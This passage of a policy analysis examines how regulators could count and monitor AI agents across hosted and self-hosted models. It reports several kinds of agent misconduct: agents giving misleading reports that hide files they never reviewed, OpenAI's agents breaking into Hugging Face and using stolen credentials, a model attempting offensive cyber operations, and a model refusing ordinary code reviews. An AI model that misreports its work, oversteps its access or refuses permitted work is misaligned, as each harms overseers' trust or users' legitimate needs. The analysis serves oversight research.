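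Agent tasks and coding together make up 68 percent of open-weight tokens and 62 percent of closed-model tokens. The differences are proportionally larger in some small categories. Security audits make up 1.1 percent of open-weight tokens and 0.3 percent of closed-model tokens, while customer support makes up 0.8 percent and 2.6 percent, respectively.

People also use different open-weight models for quite different things. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests made in late 2025 through AI Ping, a mostly Chinese service for reaching hosted models. Professional services dominated the labelled traffic to Qwen models, creative writing dominated MiniMax's, and content marketing dominated Kimi's. A regulator with good figures for one open-weight family could easily be wrong about how people use another.

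### What small models can and can't do

The models that firms run in their own offices are often much smaller than those on OpenRouter. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, all run through Ollama, with OpenAI's GPT-5. The 30 tasks used the same eight simple tools and a made-up database, so changes on live websites couldn't affect the results. The table compares GPT-5 with gemma4:26b, the open-weight model that passed the most tasks overall. Karmakar and Chatterjee counted the models as equivalent if they were confident that the true difference was under 10 points.

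| What the tasks required | gemma4:26b passed | GPT-5 passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% | gemma4:26b ahead |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% | Equivalent |
| Two tool calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% | Unclear |
| A choice that depends on an earlier result | 53.3% | 51.1% | Unclear |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% | Unclear |
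| Long planning under lasting constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% | GPT-5 ahead |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% | Equivalent |

The overall tie slightly overstates how well the small model did relative to GPT-5. All nine of GPT-5's failures without tools came from one summary task, where it paraphrased the text in words the automatic marker didn't recognise. If those answers had passed, GPT-5 would have led by about three points.

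Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend small open-weight models for routine steps and large frontier models for planning, which is roughly how the wholesaler divides its work. If many firms did this, the hidden agents would do simpler tasks than the visible ones. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved more often in simple tasks than in complex ones, so an estimate based on the visible agents might overstate how autonomous agents are in general. But a firm might also stop checking its local model's work because each step is so simple, and then the estimate would be too low.

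AgentFloor measures ability, so it can't show which tasks firms delegate. GPT-5 was about nine months old when the paper appeared, and hosts offer open-weight models with far more than 32 billion parameters. On OpenRouter, where customers can choose those larger models, multi-step planning made up 6.8 percent of open-weight tokens and 6.4 percent of closed-model tokens. The division between simple and complex work is therefore more likely to matter for self-hosted agents than for agents that use a host.

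### The same model on different hosts

Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them and could report figures from their own customers. Those figures may not hold for other users, because an open-weight model can behave quite differently on another company's hardware. Hosts may compress the weights to save memory, run them with different software or set different limits.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on six open-weight models, each offered by competing hosts. The host barely mattered on easy tasks. All nine hosts of Llama 3.3 70B tested on classification scored 100 percent. On multi-step maths, accuracy for the same model ranged from 40 to 75 percent across 11 hosts. The maths test was short, so chance may explain some of the spread, but in a larger test one Llama host still did very badly on multi-step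 reasoning, even though it nearly matched the others on knowledge questions. Price was no guide to accuracy. After 13 days, the cheapest host that was both accurate and reliable had changed in 4 of 17 cases.

Agents running the same model can also perform differently on different hosts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files and asked agents to review the files. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61 percent of the defects when Baidu hosted the model and 42 percent when Novita did. It read every file in 14 of 50 runs on Baidu and 19 of 50 on Novita.

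Some differences have known causes. *DiFR* (2025) ran 2,000 prompts on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness switched off, and found that their outputs diverged from those of a reference copy by varying amounts. One host advertised a lower-precision version of the model, and its results were consistent with that. Li and colleagues found that hosts also differ in how much text they let a model read at once, so a long session that works on one host may be impossible on another.

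Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has noticed the same problem. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a "stark contrast" between Moonshot's own service and third-party hosts on one benchmark, and says further tests found such differences to be widespread. Moonshot published tests for hosts, including one that checks whether the model calls tools when it should and in the right format. A host that failed this test could cause an agent to retry more often or require a person to step in. Moonshot's figures for requests per task and human involvement might then describe only its own customers.

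### How close Kimi K3 came to the closed frontier

Since Moonshot announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, there has been less reason to think that open-weight models are too weak to do the same work as closed ones. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Fable 5 did better on a test of long office projects that require spreadsheets, memos and presentations.

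Kimi K3 also cost nearly as much to use as some closed models. Running the whole index on it cost $2,437, against $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 produced text about half as fast. Customers who chose it therefore probably wanted more than a cheap model for simple jobs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

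Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reports, but few firms could run the model on their own premises. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Its near-frontier performance is therefore better evidence about agents that use a hosted copy than about self-hosted ones. The licence requires larger businesses that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, which should therefore at least know who they are, but it doesn't require this of firms that use the model internally.

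Other measurements put open-weight models a few months to most of a year behind:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.
- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.
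- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

Open-weight models can probably do most everyday agent work despite a lag of this size. The lag might still affect the longest unsupervised tasks, which regulators would most like to know about.

### The same tasks in the same scaffold

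The study by Smyth and colleagues also comes closest to a fair comparison between open-weight and closed models, because it gave both kinds the same five file-review tasks. The four open-weight models and the three Claude models all ran inside Claude Code. Smyth and colleagues checked whether each agent had opened every file it was asked to review and, if not, whether it hid the gap in its final report.

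| Models | Scaffold | Runs that missed at least one file | Of those, misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models | Claude Code | 61% | 75% |
| Three Claude models | Claude Code | 63% | 73% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | Codex | 73% | 94% |

The open-weight models and the Claude models behaved almost identically in the same scaffold. The gap between the two groups of closed models was much larger, although the study can't show how much of it came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. This suggests that a reporting form should record which scaffold an agent uses as well as which model.

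The result supports using visible agents as stand-ins, at least for one kind of behaviour on one kind of work. Software work is also common in the other datasets, including Anthropic's sample of tool calls and Stein's count of published tools. But programmers are easy to study because they use public registries and coding agents that keep detailed logs, so their prominence may partly reflect what researchers can observe. The tests also ran without a human user, so they can't show whether people supervise open-weight agents as closely as closed-model agents.

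### People who want to avoid scrutiny

People with something to hide may prefer to run a model on private hardware for secrecy, and they can also change how the model behaves. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist hostile prompts well. In tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

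But a user who runs an open-weight model to avoid monitoring has to find suitable hardware and give up the best models, or at least wait some months for an equivalent. Some people seem to risk using a monitored service anyway, judging by the fraudulent Claude accounts that Anthropic has alleged and perhaps by the key-stealing code in its sample. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was evaluating them at the time.

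These cases show that serious problems also occur on visible routes, but not that they are rarer on hidden ones. Companies find misuse where they monitor for it, and nobody monitors a model running on someone's home server. There seems to be no published count of misuse cases broken down by how the agent accessed its model.

Many people who avoid scrutiny have lawful reasons. Open-weight models are used for a high share of security audits, perhaps partly because closed models refuse some of them. In the file-review study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three code reviews because of its security safeguards, although each was an ordinary request to find problems in a company's own code. None of the open-weight models refused. A hospital that keeps its agent in-house to protect patients' records may also supervise it more closely than most firms supervise theirs.

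The hidden part could therefore contain both unusually careful users and unusually reckless ones. Its average rate of unsupervised activity might match the visible rate even if it held most of the dangerous cases. Data from visible agents would then give a good estimate of autonomy across all agents but a poor estimate of misuse.

### A comparison of matched tasks

For ordinary business use, the deciding question is whether people supervise hidden and visible agents equally on the same kind of task. Suppose the visible activity is half simple tasks and half complex ones, and the rates without human involvement are 13 and 33 percent, as in Anthropic's data. The visible average is 23 percent. If the hidden activity is 80 percent simple tasks and the rates for each kind of task are the same, its average is 17 percent:

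0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 33% = 17%

A regulator could make this correction without seeing any hidden sessions, by surveying firms about what they use their agents for. But if firms that self-host leave 30 percent of simple tasks unsupervised instead of 13 percent, the average for hidden sessions is about 31 percent, and the correction would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

To find out which is true, researchers would need logs from deployers on both routes. They would match sessions by task, length and scaffold, then compare how often no person approved or interrupted the agent's actions. Claude Code would be a convenient place to start, since people run it with both Anthropic's models and local ones. About 700 sessions on each route would usually be enough to distinguish a 10 percent rate from a 15 percent rate, though the study would need more in practice because sessions from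 the same firm tend to be alike.

The sample would have to include firms that only self-host. Comparing two models within the wholesaler would show whether the model makes a difference, but not whether firms that avoid outside services have different habits. Researchers would also have to repeat the study after any reporting law took effect, because the law could change which firms self-host.

People who use agents for crime wouldn't volunteer their logs. The best evidence about them would probably come from investigations, if police and security firms recorded whether each agent had used a developer's service, a host or a private machine. Even a few hundred such records would give a first idea of how misuse divides among these routes, although they would leave out undetected cases.

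## Whether partial reports can be combined without double counting

When the wholesaler's agent orders a payment, the order appears in the records of the closed model's developer, the wholesaler, the payment service and, if the wholesaler uses one, the router. If the law made every party report, a regulator who added up the reports would count one payment up to four times. Another firm's agent might sort files on an office server with an open-weight model. If that firm filed no report, the regulator would count none of the agent's actions.

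The table adds up the tool calls in the wholesaler's session, assuming that the planning requests go through a router.

| Party | Tool calls it would report |
|---|---|
| Developer of the closed model | 4 |
| Router | 4 |
| Wholesaler | 12 |
| Email service | 8 |
| Payment service | 4 |
| Sum of the reports | 32 |
| Tool calls that took place | 12 |

Dividing the sum by an average number of reporters would not correct it, because the number of reporters depends on the route. Each payment appears in four reports and each email in two. If the wholesaler moved its planning requests to the model in its office, the sum would drop from 32 to 24, although the agent would do the same work.

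### What to count

| Unit | Who can count it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Developers, hosts and routers, from billing records; a self-hosting deployer, from its logs | Long sessions inflate the count |
| Tool call | Whoever runs the model sees the order, the tool provider sees the result, and the deployer sees both | One call may pay one supplier or 200 |
| Session | The deployer; others only if requests carry a session number | A session that uses two models can look like two sessions |
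| Agent | The deployer or the agent builder | Agents can start, copy and replace other agents |
| Hour of unattended work | The deployer, from the scaffold's log | It needs rules for waiting and for parallel work |

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could request and the party that usually holds each one. Hosts have the total volume of use, which they could break down by region or industry. Application developers know how much their products use tools. Because these parties hold different figures, no single unit suits all of them. Even a large developer may be unable to count sessions, as Anthropic found with its own API traffic.

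Agents are probably the worst unit to count. The wholesaler's clerk restarts the invoice agent each morning, so a year's work could count as one agent or about 250. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that an agent may also start others, including copies of itself, and that methods for detecting this were lacking. They added that investigators may have to combine two agents' logs if one agent continues the other's work.

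Hours of unattended work come closest to what regulators want to know about autonomy. But if an agent starts ten sub-agents that all work unattended for the same hour, someone has to decide whether to count one hour or ten. Usually only the deployer can count these hours, which prevents double counting across reports but leaves no one else with records that could confirm the figure.

Tool calls are the best unit for joining reports, since both the party that runs the model and the party that provides the tool record them. The term still needs a definition, because a payment order that a clerk refuses appears in the model developer's records but never reaches the payment service.

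### One reporter for each route

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to name one party to report each request. The party that runs the model is a good choice, because one model in one place normally answers each request. The developer would report requests to its own service. Amazon would report the requests it handles on Bedrock, and Anthropic would report those it handles for Microsoft's customers. If a request went through a router, the host would report it and the router wouldn't. A self-hosting firm would report its own requests.

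Under this rule, the closed model's developer would report 10 requests and 4 tool calls from the wholesaler's session, and the wholesaler would report 40 requests and 8 tool calls. The totals, 50 requests and 12 tool calls, would be correct. The rule would need some more detailed provisions. For example, a router may try a second host if the first one fails, so only the host that answered should count the request.

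The same rule doesn't work for sessions, because the developer and the wholesaler would both report the same session and the regulator would count it twice. Hosts also can't tell whether a person approved an action. Lawmakers could therefore require whoever runs the model to report requests and tokens, and deployers to report sessions and approvals. The regulator would not add the two sets of figures together.

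If hosts broke down their volume by industry code, as Stein and colleagues suggest, a regulator could still compare the traffic from wholesalers with the requests implied by wholesalers' own reports. A large shortfall in the reports would suggest that many firms weren't reporting. Hosts might object that such figures would show competitors where the market has gaps, a problem Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison would also miss firms that only self-host, because their requests don't pass through a reporting host.

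### A shared identifier

Another remedy is to let everyone report and then remove the duplicates. Chan and colleagues write that designing an agent identifier involves choosing which outputs carry it, who can see it, and how specific it is. Removing duplicates is demanding because every model request and tool call has to carry an identifier specific enough to distinguish each action from the next, and every reporting company has to record it.

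In the wholesaler's case it might work like this:

1. When the clerk starts the agent, the scaffold creates a random session number and attaches it to every model request.
2. The model service gives each tool call in its reply a number of its own, as the main services already do.
3. The scaffold carries out the call and sends both numbers to the payment service.
4. Each company includes the numbers in its report, and the regulator counts each call number once.

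If the reports shared only a session number, the regulator might see 4 payment orders from the model's developer and 4 payments from the payment service in the same session, and couldn't tell whether they were 4 actions or 8. With call numbers, it could match each order to its payment. It could also tell that an order with no matching payment must have failed or been refused, which neither company could report alone.

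The companies also have to define each field the same way, which is the purpose of a common logging format. A record might contain the session and call numbers, the time, the kind of action and whether it took effect. It might also include which other agent, if any, started the one that acted, and whether a person approved the action, a preset rule allowed it or nobody checked. For most actions, only the deployer could fill in the approval field.

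Programmers already trace requests through large systems in a similar way. The web standard Trace Context defines a header with one number for the whole chain of requests and another for the current step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, publishes common field names for models, agents and tool calls. Firms mostly use both to find faults in their own software. A payment company that receives the numbers has no particular reason to keep them.

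Standards for identifying agents across companies were still immature in 2026. Ansari found no method in use that outsiders could verify, and the Model Context Protocol removed its session identifier in July. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year after enactment to publish standards. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of agents.

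The standards would also cover how to check who built and operates an agent without relying on the vendor's word, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill would require federal agencies and contractors to use such safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, but most other organisations could ignore the standards. If each firm keeps its own inventory, a payment service and a model developer wouldn't have matching numbers unless NIST's format required them.

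An operator could easily defeat the scheme, since it controls the scaffold that sends the numbers. If the wholesaler deleted them, the regulator couldn't match its payments and might count them twice. The wholesaler could also make one session look like 50 by creating a new session number for every request, or make a thousand agents look like one by giving them all the same number. The payment service could refuse requests with no number, but it would have trouble recognizing a misleading number, since the numbers are random. A digital signature would show who sent the number, but it wouldn't prove that the sender had numbered its sessions correctly.

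Most firms would gain little from this kind of trickery. Old software that doesn't send the numbers would probably cause more trouble. Some actions also have no second record to match, whatever the standard. If the agent only sorts files on the office server, for example, the count depends entirely on the wholesaler.

### Estimating the total from overlap

The first two remedies produce a count of reported agents without duplicates. Statisticians can also estimate how many agents go unreported, using a method that biologists developed to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

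Suppose a group of hosts reports 1,000 agents, a group of tool providers reports 800, and 200 appear in both datasets. The tool providers saw 200 of the hosts' 1,000 agents, or 20 percent. If they also saw 20 percent of all agents, their 800 must be a fifth of the total:

1,000 × 800 / 200 = 4,000

The two datasets contain 1,600 different agents between them, so the method implies that 2,400 agents appear in neither.

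The estimate depends on the assumption that the tool providers see the same percentage of all agents as of the hosts' agents. Suppose the country has 4,000 agents that use commercial services and another 2,000 that run on private hardware and never call an outside tool. The 2,000 appear in neither dataset, so the estimate stays at 4,000, although the true total is 6,000.

The estimate is also too low if private agents turn up in both datasets but less often than others. Let *a* be an agent's chance of appearing in the first dataset and *b* its chance of appearing in the second. With *N* agents in total, the method gives roughly:

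*N* × (average of *a* × average of *b*) / average of *ab*

If agents that are hard to find in one dataset are also hard to find in the other, the average of *ab* is larger than the product of the averages of *a* and *b*, and the estimate is less than *N*. If 5,000 agents had a 40 percent chance of appearing in each dataset and another 5,000 had a 10 percent chance, each dataset would contain about 2,500 agents and about 850 would appear in both. The estimate would then be about 7,350 instead of 10,000.

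The problem goes away if just one of the two datasets reaches every kind of agent equally well. Go back to the country with 6,000 agents, and suppose the tool providers see 20 percent of the private agents too. They would now report 1,200 agents, still with 200 in common with the hosts:

1,000 × 1,200 / 200 = 6,000

This is correct, even though no private agent appears in the hosts' data. It is a strong reason to use a random survey of firms as one of the datasets. Companies' records leave out whole classes of agent, but a random sample should include self-hosting firms in proportion to their number. The survey would still miss agents that firms don't know about.

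Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If a quarter of the 200 shared agents had lost their identifiers, the regulator would find only 150 matches, and the estimate would rise from 4,000 to about 5,300. The errors from self-hosting and missing identifiers could therefore partly cancel out, but by an unknown amount. The datasets also have to cover the same period and use the same definition of an agent.

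Even a good estimate of the number of agents may be a poor guide to how much they do. An agent that works all day is more likely to appear in both datasets than one that somebody tried twice, so the missing agents may do less than average. A busy agent on private hardware would be an exception, possibly an important one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two companies each held part of the evidence and took several days to put it together. The table follows the sequence in OpenAI's later technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

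| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous agent system had broken in; it disclosed this publicly but didn't know which model was involved | No known connection to its own agents |
| 17 July | – | It had learned of the disclosure, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | – | An alert showed unusual activity in its research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
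| 20 July | It had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI now found, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server | Its agents' saved files contained Hugging Face credentials |
| 21 July | – | It publicly identified its own models as the source |

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, so it could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched. But it couldn't tell whether the model was a closed one whose safeguards had failed or an open-weight one without any. This is an extreme case of the tool provider's position, which is to have good evidence of effects but little evidence of their source.

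OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents in its own tests, so it should have been able to see nearly everything. Yet it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. A deployer with nearly complete records can still be unaware of what its agents have done if nobody checks those records in time.

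The match was possible because both companies had records of the same two credentials and the same account on another company's storage service, although nobody had designed this evidence for matching. An official agent identifier would probably not have helped, since an agent that takes an unauthorised route is unlikely to attach one. If a criminal had run the agents on private hardware, there might have been no second company to make the match, and Hugging Face could have been left with only what it knew on 16 July.

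The case also shows how easily incident statistics could include the same event more than once. If both companies had filed a report by 19 July, an official would have had two apparently unrelated incidents. In a later update to its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. If those services had filed reports too, there could have been six reports of one incident.

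### Duties proposed after the intrusion

OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion under American state law. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It was arguable whether the intrusion met all of these conditions.

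OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much an incident would teach the government or the public about risk, even if nobody was harmed. A company could send a short notice, then a full report once it had the problem under control. Officials would have the power to investigate and could share reports confidentially with federal agencies and allied governments. Some state laws restrict such sharing. The AI Act already allows confidentiality agreements with countries outside the EU.

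A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill would create a public federal register of these developers and set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report do not require any harm to have occurred.

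Shorter deadlines for developers might have made little difference in July. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI found the link on 20 July, the report would have been due two days after the company's public statement. The delay came from connecting two sets of evidence. An office that received technical details from both victims and developers could have searched for shared credentials and account names as soon as it had both sets. The state laws that Arnold and Llerena discuss put the duty to report on developers, so Hugging Face's evidence would have had to reach the office another way.

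The office would also need forms that allow for several parties. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for focusing on single agents and single-cause events. A form based on that guidance would have been hard to fill in for an event involving many agents, two models and half a dozen companies.

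### A public body to join the records

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should take the lead in linking data about AI use, because companies have little incentive to share it and outside researchers have little access. They want to connect data on where firms build models into products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Combining incident reports with usage data would give a rate of incidents instead of only a count.

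Stein and colleagues suggest two models from the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys under a 2017 law. They describe voluntary cooperation as lighter and more flexible than a legal duty, but warn that it could bias the data towards the companies most willing to help. Mandatory reporting, they say, may be essential for information critical to safety. Under its rule for large traders, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission identifies these traders so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. Reports on AI agents present the same problem when one agent appears in several companies' records.

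A joined dataset is more intrusive than its parts. Suppose someone's agent books a clinic appointment, pays for it and emails their employer about a day off. The clinic, the bank and the email service each see one step. Anyone who could link the three records would know that this person had paid for treatment and what the agent had told the employer.

Encryption could prevent the companies from making the link. The scaffold would encrypt the session number with the public body's key, producing a different code each time. Two companies that compared their records could not match the codes, but the public body could decrypt both and get the same number. The public body could then link everything, and so could anyone who stole its key and data.

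It could limit that danger by collecting much less. The scaffold might mark one session in a thousand at random, and companies would report only on the marked ones. In a country with 10 million sessions a day, this would still give 10,000 marked sessions. If 10 percent of those ran without human approval, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 9.4 to 10.6 percent, provided the sessions were independent and operators marked them honestly. The marks would almost never help investigate a particular incident, because the session involved would almost certainly be unmarked.

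The limits proposed for hosts' and routers' records could also apply to the joined dataset, so that it would provide totals for most purposes and names only for a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues also suggest a data trust, in which users, or representatives accountable to them, decide how the data may be used.

Companies would want confidentiality too, since figures by industry or region could reveal their plans. Stein and colleagues caution that in other fields where governments have promised full secrecy for this kind of monitoring, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. Publishing the totals while protecting individual records would avoid the worst of this conflict.

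It might also be wise to keep the statistics separate from enforcement. A firm that runs its agents on its own server is often the only source of information about them, and it will answer more frankly if the answer can't lead to a fine. The office that investigates intrusions, however, needs named records and the power to act on them. Two separate bodies would cost more and would have to agree on shared identifiers, but firms could then report their agents for statistical purposes without also reporting them to investigators.
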